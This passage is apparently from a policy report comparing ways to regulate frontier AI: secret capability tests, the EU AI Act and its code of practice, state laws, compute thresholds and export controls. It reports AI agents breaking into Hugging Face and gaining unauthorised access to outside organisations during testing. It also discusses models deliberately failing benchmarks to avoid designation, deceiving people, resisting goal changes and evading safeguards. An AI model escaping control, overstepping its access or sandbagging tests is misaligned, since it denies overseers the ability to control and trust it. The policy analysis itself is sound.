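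The Center also fears favouritism. It imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while clearing another from a company in which the president's family had invested. The Center offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. The administration's actual conduct is harder to interpret. It asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only company to face restrictions. But it gave Anthropic, which was already fighting it in court, a legal order that threatened criminal penalties. The models may have differed enough to justify this, but nobody outside the government can check without a published threshold.

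There are two main arguments for secrecy. First, a realistic test of hacking ability includes methods that work against real systems, so publishing it would teach attackers some of those methods and might reveal which flaws the NSA knows about. Second, developers could train their models to the test. OpenAI's experience with ExploitBench shows how exposure can spoil a test, although the company worried that Astra might look more capable than it was. A developer that wanted to avoid the covered designation would want its model to look less capable, and could train it to fail the benchmark's particular tasks while remaining just as good at hacking.

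These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but not the other information the administration has withheld. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability is two sentences long, has been public since 2025 and would not help a hacker. It was specific enough for OpenAI to recognise in early August that Astra might qualify and to start strengthening its security more than three weeks before confirming the rating. The government could publish a similar description of its threshold, along with its deadlines, its rules for choosing trusted partners and a way to appeal, without disclosing the test questions.

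The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the companies most affected, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, may already know roughly where they stand. That does not help a smaller developer that has never dealt with the NSA, or a business deciding which model to build its products on. Secrecy also weakens the case for restricting only a few capabilities, which is attractive largely because it ties restrictions to what a model can do rather than who made it.

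### Putting the review into law

The Center for American Progress wants the government to keep the power to restrict models. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the executive a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These checks would apply whichever legal authority the administration used, including export controls.

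In August the Center described two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. There is no sign that either has become law. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, despite urgent warnings from the industry. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day around the start of December. A few days later VandeHei still described the companies as policing themselves.

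A statute could settle who may restrict a model and how its developer can challenge the decision. It might not end the secrecy, since Congress could create a formal licence and leave the benchmark classified. Writing a test score into the law would be a mistake, because Astra has already reached the maximum on one of the public benchmarks. Procedures would last longer than a score, and a president could not revoke them without Congress, as any president can with Executive Order 14409.

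## The case for a broad public list that includes manipulation and loss of control

Under Executive Order 14409, US officials test models for one capability against a secret threshold. Supporters of a broad list instead want regulators to publish all the risks they are concerned about, and each developer of a leading model to assess its model for every one. Developers would also have to look for unlisted dangers and consider harms that build up over years.

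A slow harm can be as hard to undo as a sudden one. A model that talks to hundreds of millions of people could gradually change what they believe without causing any single event to investigate, and by the time researchers proved the harm, it might be too late to repair. OpenAI's criteria for severe, measurable threats led it to stop tracking persuasion, and a regulator that copied those criteria would probably do the same.

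Supporters argue that loss of control belongs on the list because rules about who may use a model would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Publishing the list also means developers don't have to guess at a secret threshold.

The European Union has gone furthest in this direction, with its AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies it.

### What the EU means by systemic risk

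The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models concern "systemic risk". The definition appears in the annotated text of *Article 55* published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It has three parts:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
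- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale "across the value chain", which includes the businesses that build products on a model.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it.

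This definition covers almost any kind of harm, as long as the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. If a much older and weaker model could do the same damage, the risk falls outside the definition. The examples in the Act's preamble are still wide-ranging. In the European Commission's text, *Recital 110* mentions weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, but also discriminatory content, disinformation and loss of privacy.

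Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their infrastructure from intruders. It does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Independent experts appointed by the Commission supplied much of this detail in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute has republished the chapter.

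The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the law. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to a clause reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

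### Four fixed risks, and a search for others

Every signatory has to assess four risks, whatever its model is for:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, which includes making it much easier for malicious people to develop or use such weapons.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
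- Harmful manipulation, defined as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The last definition is narrower than its name suggests. It would cover a model that could deceive a million voters, but probably not one that helps a swindler deceive one pensioner in the same way. Automated AI research comes under loss of control because the drafters listed "autonomously creating or improving AI models" among the ways control might be lost. They did not name code-breaking, but it fits under cyber offence.

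Signatories then have to look for further risks. They start from the five types of harm in the legal definition, with examples that include public mental health, privacy, economic security, the environment, the welfare of animals and concentration of power. A candidate must have the essential features of a systemic risk, which restate the definition. The Code also lists six features that contribute to a risk being systemic:

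- It grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other risks.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

Unlike OpenAI's five tests, these six features are considerations to weigh, not requirements. Measurability is not among them, so a slow harm can qualify because it reaches many people and is hard to reverse, even if nobody can yet measure it well. This partly answers thezvi's complaint about OpenAI's list.

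The drafters also asked developers to consider what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. They listed 14 capabilities that might be sources of risk and ten "propensities", such as a model's tendency to deceive or to resist changes to its goals. Loss of control depends on both, because a model that could disable its own monitoring is much less worrying if it never tries.

The weakness is that developers themselves search for further risks, and they have a commercial reason to conclude that their models pose none beyond the four compulsory ones. They must, however, take account of relevant information from the Commission's AI Office and the Act's scientific panel, so officials can at least point out what they have missed.

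### From scenario to release

Suppose a developer is assessing a new model for harmful manipulation. It first writes scenarios, perhaps one in which a political campaign uses the model to hold thousands of personal conversations with undecided voters. It also gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents or interviews with experts.

The developer then tests the model. The testers have to work at least as hard to bring out the ability as people who might misuse it would, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer has searched and found nobody qualified, or the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process.

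The developer next estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express this estimate as a probability distribution or as a label such as "moderate". It then compares the estimate with the tiers in its own safety framework. For the four compulsory risks, these tiers must describe measurable capabilities and include at least one level that the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's ability or the safeguards fail.

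If the risk is acceptable by these criteria, the developer may go ahead. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, limiting who can use the model or withdrawing it, and then repeat the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that continues until every identified risk is acceptable.

Because each company sets its own tiers, two developers could get the same test result and reach opposite decisions. They have to justify their tiers to the AI Office, but the Code contains no common score for persuasion or hacking that would make their decisions consistent.

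The developer sends its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. The office can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. Developers must generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

The public gets much less than the AI Office, because developers publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove commercially sensitive details. Most of the evidence about a particular model therefore stays private, even though the list of risks is public. Even the AI Office may not see everything, because developers can redact what their countries' national security laws require them to. For American companies, that might include their results on the NSA's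 classified benchmark.

Developers must also report serious incidents within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. That works for a breach, but a gradual change in public opinion has no obvious starting date and many possible causes, so this part of the Code is unlikely to catch the slow harms that supporters of a broad list worry about.

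### What the Commission can do

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code, under *Article 92* of the Act in the European Commission's consolidated text. Under *Article 93*, it can request safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

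A developer that refuses risks a fine, which *Article 101* caps at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to share its preliminary findings and hear the company before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel it. The rules on recalls are looser, because the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting one but does not have to. The Commission says it prefers to begin with informal technical discussions and will use its formal powers when those are not enough.

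The first test of these powers concerns the summer's escapes. One was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

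Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts internal testing. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the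 EU has put loss of control on its list but cannot act on it inside the developer's own test environment, where an escape may be most likely.

### Shorter and longer lists elsewhere

California and New York have also passed laws that make developers publish how they assess dangerous capabilities, but their lists are shorter. *California SB 53* (2025) covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

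The words "single incident" exclude almost every slow harm. Manipulation is not listed, although the theft entry could cover a model that defrauded people on its own if it took enough money. The cyber entry covers attacks that a model carries out by itself but, surprisingly, seems to exclude those in which a criminal directs the model closely at every step. California does require reports about warning signs, however. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must report a model that deliberately evades their safeguards, normally within 15 days.

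New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the act's focus on cyberattacks, biological weapons and damage to infrastructure with other state laws about bias and consumer deception. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. Both states now require large developers to explain their thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

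China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, is guidance rather than law. It covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control, as well as manipulation of public opinion, job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots.

| Risk | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 (New York's amended act is similar) | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Compulsory | Named | Named |
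| Cyber-offence | Compulsory | Named, if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Named |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Named | Named |
| Manipulation of the public | Compulsory | Omitted | Named |
| Slower social harms | Developer must consider them | Omitted | Named |

All three lists include loss of control. They disagree mainly about manipulation and slower social harms.

### Is the list too long?

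Critics of a broad list argue that good evaluators are scarce, and that testing for vague social risks takes time away from testing for hacking or biological weapons. The Code's drafters foresaw part of this problem and included an exception for developers that cannot find a qualified outside tester. Regulators are short of people too. In their statement on the final text, the experts who led the drafting wrote that the AI Office's staff were exceptional but "not many", and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They wanted the unit responsible for AI safety to grow to 100 people.

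Critics also object that some of the harms are political. Competent testers can agree on whether an exploit works but may not agree on when persuasion becomes "distortion". MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* warned that an earlier provision on large-scale election interference would be hard to apply and left developers considerable room to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The final text has a tighter definition, but developers still set the tiers. If officials decided instead, a government could call its opponents' arguments manipulation. China's government already censors political speech, and an entry about public opinion gives it another justification for doing so.

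Supporters reply that assessing a risk demands much less of developers than banning a capability. Wrongly listing manipulation as a risk to assess delays a model's sale by some weeks of testing, while wrongly listing it as a forbidden capability takes the model away from customers, as happened to Fable 5's users for eighteen days. The Code also lets developers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate and match the depth of their work to the size of the risk. Many familiar social harms should be ruled out early, because weaker models can also produce biased or false text, so a developer can often argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

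This reply is convincing about testing, but it understates the possible consequences. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable has promised not to proceed, and the Commission can request a recall. The assessment remains a light burden only while developers choose their own tiers and officials accept them. If the AI Office insisted on strict tiers for manipulation, the duty to assess it could become a ban on some models, and officials would have to decide which kinds of influence are harmful.

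The worry about scarce testers is easier to address, because the developers who pay for most of the testing are among the richest companies. But the AI Office has to read all their reports, and its workload depends on how many developers the law covers. The drafters assumed 5 to 15. They warned that the Act's compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, most of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better way to decide which models to include.

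## The case for drawing the line at training compute

OpenAI's list and the EU's both start from named dangers. Supporters of compute thresholds think this is the wrong method, because a model's abilities in programming, chemistry and persuasion tend to improve together as developers train it on an enormous amount of text and code. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will reduce a model's average error in predicting text, but they are much worse at predicting which new tasks the model will be able to do. A regulator with a list of skills has to wait for the finished model, and may then find that it can do something dangerous that nobody thought to list.

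Supporters would therefore draw the line earlier, at the computing power used for training. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use.

New abilities are not always a surprise. Models' progress on Britain's simulated company attack, for example, took eighteen months, which gave officials some time to see the trend. There is another reason to act before training, however. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley argues that if a government waits until a catastrophically dangerous model exists, it may be unable to contain it. He points out that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so even a government that deleted every copy of a model might be unable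 to prove it to a rival.

### How to estimate training compute

Engineers use a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of floating-point operations used in training, N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. The computer does one multiplication and one addition to produce a prediction, then about four more operations to calculate how to adjust the parameter to reduce the error.

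Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so N includes only these "active" parameters. If a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is more than double the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but about a quarter of the 10<sup>26</sup> used in US rules. To reach the US threshold with the same data, the developer would need a model with about 830 billion active parameters.

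The formula leaves out some computation, such as later stages of training in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. A developer can count this computation by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and the time they ran.

The American figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, Biden set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, since a specialised model might be dangerous after much less training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later used 10<sup>26</sup> to define the frontier models that SB 53 covers.

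### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced a week before Biden left office, remains the fullest attempt to build export controls around training compute. BIS used compute as a proxy for the capabilities it was concerned about. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an intelligence assessment that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations and assist mass surveillance.

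Under the rule, a company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, whatever the destination. Foreign developers needed one too if they had trained the model on chips that were themselves under US control. BIS divided the world into three groups, with different rules for chips and for weights:

| Where the recipient is based | Advanced chips | Controlled weights |
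|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Licence exception or presumption of approval | Licence exception, with secure storage |
| Most other countries | Presumption of approval up to a national quota, then denial | Presumption of denial |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

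BIS set the quotas in "total processing performance" (TPP), its measure of a chip's speed. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from AGORA's online archive of AI laws, gives most countries 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800, so each of these countries could have bought around 50,000 of them. A government could get its quota raised to as much as double by giving the United States assurances. Small orders, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year for each customer, did not count towards the quota.

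Cloud companies could apply for an authorisation to build data centres around the world without a licence for each one. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), by the law firm Wiley Rein, authorised companies could put no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one non-partner country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as saying the aim was to keep frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries.

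BIS exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, presumably because foreigners could download the better model. To apply this exemption, officials had to estimate how many operations it would take to train a model that matched the best open one on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If they estimated 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> needed no licence.

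This was a sensible way to stop the control from becoming pointless, but it brought back the capability tests that a compute threshold is supposed to avoid. Officials would have had to choose the benchmarks, decide how to combine them, and estimate training costs while developers kept finding cheaper methods.

The rule interfered less with ordinary users than the June 2026 order against Anthropic did. Foreigners could still use a controlled model over the internet, because BIS was restricting copies of the weights. Data centres holding the weights under the rule's security conditions had to limit how much information could leave through each interface, to stop anyone extracting the weights bit by bit. BIS also exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States and the partner countries from the deemed export requirement for weights, so Anthropic's foreign staff could generally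 have kept working.

### Why the Trump administration dropped it

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) attributes the decision to complaints from the technology industry and from other countries. The department said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation".

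Some critics thought the rule would drive countries away from the United States. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that countries outside the partner group had a reason to turn to open-weight models, because a developer could escape the controls on weights by publishing them. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek could then present themselves as the backers of open development. This is plausible, but nobody can check it because the government never enforced the rule.

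The episode is weak evidence against compute thresholds. The most controversial parts limited how many chips countries could buy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), no existing model met the threshold for weights in January 2025, so it had not yet affected anyone.

BIS took another eighteen months to remove the rule from its regulations. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes the guidance BIS issued on the day of the announcement, which covered smuggling, the use of chips to train AI models, and Chinese-made chips. Morrison Foerster note that companies were meanwhile unsure whether some parts of the rule were still valid. The November 2026 rule settled most of this uncertainty by deleting the entry for weights and most of the other provisions. BIS kept an exception for companies that make or store chips, and it kept applying its controls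 worldwide to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

### The November 2026 chip rule

Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, because a recent executive order replaced one term with the other.

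Its main control targets companies from China and other restricted places that rent chips they cannot buy. In 2009, BIS concluded that the export regulations did not cover renting out computing power over the internet, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia.

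The licence requirement applies once a data centre provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. If each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a reasonable speed for training, 760 of them would take two and a half years to train the model in the earlier example and more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The limit therefore leaves room for much ordinary cloud business, but not for training a frontier model at a competitive pace.

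BIS counts data centres together if their operators have networked them to work as a single unit. Otherwise a cloud company could avoid the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, so some may succeed.

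Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips there without a licence, provided the exporter reports the transactions. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

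BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, from the data-centre control because they "do not pose the same national security threat". That is probably true of the software, but a company can use the same chips to recommend videos one month and train a language model the next, so someone has to check how it uses them. BIS assigns much of that checking to data centres and chip exporters, which must investigate who owns their customers but may find it harder to see what those customers run.

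The November rule also uses a different measure, TPP, which describes how fast chips can work, while the Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights counted all the operations used to train a model. With the entry for weights gone, US export rules no longer restrict sending a model's weights abroad based on how much compute was used to train it. The government can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did in June.

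### Capping or banning development

Some people want governments to be able to stop large training runs altogether. Barnett describes an international regime in which countries would prohibit training above a set number of operations. They would:

- move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres;
- track the production of new chips;
- inspect each other's facilities to confirm that nobody was cheating;
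- restrict research that would let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

People could keep using existing models under the cap, because Barnett assumes that none is catastrophically dangerous yet. He wants governments to preserve the ability to impose the cap, mainly by keeping track of chips while a few factories still make nearly all of the best ones. He does not argue that they must impose it now.

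Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to a November article in the magazine *Reason*. The bill has not become law. Casar has since said his priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI.

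Sanders and Casar, like Barnett, want to stop dangerous models before anyone builds them, but a ban on precursor traits is still a ban on named capabilities. Someone has to decide whether a model has a trait, and if the definition is too broad, the ban will cover useful products. *Reason*'s headline says the bill would criminalise today's AI. A limit on training operations would be much easier for a developer to understand and an inspector to apply, but it could ban a harmless model and allow a dangerous one.

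### How well compute predicts ability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. An ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years at the slower rate, or in about seven months at the faster one. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to set a sensible timetable for lowering a threshold.

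Chips also improve, and knowledge of how to use them spreads. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), an economic model from the research organisation RAND, shows how falling costs give more people an incentive to acquire a dangerous capability. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier, as the drafters of the EU Code warned, and misses newer models that have become dangerous with less training compute.

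Distillation makes the problem harder because it lets a developer transfer some of a large model's abilities to a small one with little compute. For example, training a model with 20 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, one-fortieth of the earlier example. Under the EU's preamble, developers should also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data. That helps when one company owns both models, but a developer who has copied answers from a competitor's service may not know how much compute produced them, and has an incentive not to disclose the copying.

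Computation at run time also complicates a threshold based on training compute. Many current models can work on a problem for longer before answering and often do better as a result, so a user with enough chips can get more out of a model without training it further. If this made models dangerous, Barnett writes, governments might have to monitor how people run them as well as how developers train them. He adds that making a model dangerous this way might take so much computing power that only large clusters, which his regime would already monitor, could provide it. He is especially concerned about models that can do AI research, because people could use them to discover better training methods without a large training run of their own.

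Developers might also avoid a cap by splitting one training run among many small clusters. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or by limiting the memory of unmonitored ones, but the regime becomes more intrusive as they track more chips. Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict AI research to keep a cap working for more than a few months. They could enforce this by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work.

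Even an accurate count of training compute would not distinguish Claude Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because they share an underlying model and safeguards do not change the compute used to train it. A compute threshold also treats a model trained to write software the same as one trained to predict the weather, if both took the same number of operations to train.

### Compute as a first filter

The best reply is that regulators can use a threshold to decide which developers must report their plans, protect their weights and test for dangerous abilities. The threshold does not need to identify dangerous models by itself, because regulators can use the test results to decide whether to restrict anything. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins. At the speed assumed earlier, a company using 20,000 H100s would take almost five months to reach 10<sup>26</sup>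 operations, long enough for officials to arrange tests and check the company's security before the model exists.

A compute filter also exempts most developers. A university that trains a small language model does not have to prove that the model is harmless, and a regulator with few staff can concentrate on a handful of companies. California narrows the group further by reserving its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

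The EU's rules allow for the threshold being wrong in both directions. A developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as models above it. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology improves. But it still has to find the dangerous models below the threshold, and their developers may not have tested for the relevant capabilities because nobody required them to.

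This defence works much better for reporting and testing than for an export ban or a cap on training. If a threshold is ten times too low, some developers file unnecessary reports and run unnecessary tests. Under a cap, the same error would prevent them from building useful models. Barnett would accept that loss if the alternative were a model that no government could contain, so the case for a cap depends on how likely such a model is, which cannot be determined by counting operations.

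## The case for regulating companies and uses instead of capabilities

The requirements in California's SB 53 depend on a developer's revenue as well as the compute used to train its models. Some researchers would go further and stop using a model's properties to decide whom the law covers. They want general-purpose abilities to stay widely available. Under their proposal, governments would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, punish people who misuse them, and help hospitals, utilities and other likely targets withstand attacks.

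Supporters disagree about how to combine these measures, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. The abilities that make a model dangerous also make it useful, so a government cannot withhold the danger and keep the benefit.
2. What a model can do is a poor guide to how much harm it will cause, because that also depends on who uses it and how well their targets can defend themselves.
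3. Restricting a model gives power to whoever still has it, and to the officials who decide who that is.
4. Restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, who can break the rules or use another model.
5. Laws about conduct, together with better defences, can keep the remaining harm tolerable.
6. Governments should therefore regulate companies and conduct, and leave general-purpose capabilities alone.

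Most of these premises are empirical. For example, researchers can measure whether a model helps defenders or attackers more, and compare its test scores with the harm that follows its release. The claim about power is partly a value judgement, since two people can agree on who would hold the restricted models and disagree about how much to fear their power. The claim that laws and defences are enough matters most, because someone who rejects it could accept everything else on the list and still want to restrict a model that might help kill a million people.

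### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply the law to any company that spent more than a set amount, for example $1 billion, on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Dean Ball later advised the White House on AI and has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Such a law would probably cover OpenAI.

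The proposal borrows from financial regulation. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's processes fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A developer keeps changing its models after release, and a new jailbreak or a disloyal employee can make a safe product dangerous.

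Some risks do not come from any single model. A company might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. Or a company might have one model that is very good at acting independently but has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Neither would necessarily look alarming in a test, but someone who combined them could do serious harm.

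Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to test for those properties. This is a good objection to using a capability threshold to trigger regulation. The EU mostly avoids the problem because it requires developers to test models above a compute threshold, whether or not they expect to find anything.

Under the entity-based approach, a covered company might have to disclose regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, including unreleased ones. It would also report major decisions between these disclosures. Nobody would need to define a "new model", so it would not matter whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as one model or two.

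This approach can be light or strict. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from disclosure to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear power plants face, without choosing among them. Officials would also still have to judge capabilities. If a company discloses that its latest model can break into most web browsers, they have to decide whether to do anything about it.

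The approach also works only while dangerous models come from a few rich companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and they say they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating those models. They suggest massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure and doubt that strict limits on possessing models would work without close international cooperation.

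### Punishing misuse

Many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud and breaking into computers, are already crimes. Criminal law can also distinguish between spreading knowledge and helping a criminal. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have outlawed distributing any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covers only people who knowingly aid a crime. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

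Prosecution deters people the police can find and arrest, so it would probably have done little to stop the 2025 hacking campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state.

Legislatures can also regulate lawful uses, but this may burden far more people than regulating developers does. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and other important services. Because the bill defined "decision" broadly, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that determined who saw the advertisement. Rules for users also do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people, because its users would have no good way to detect the deception.

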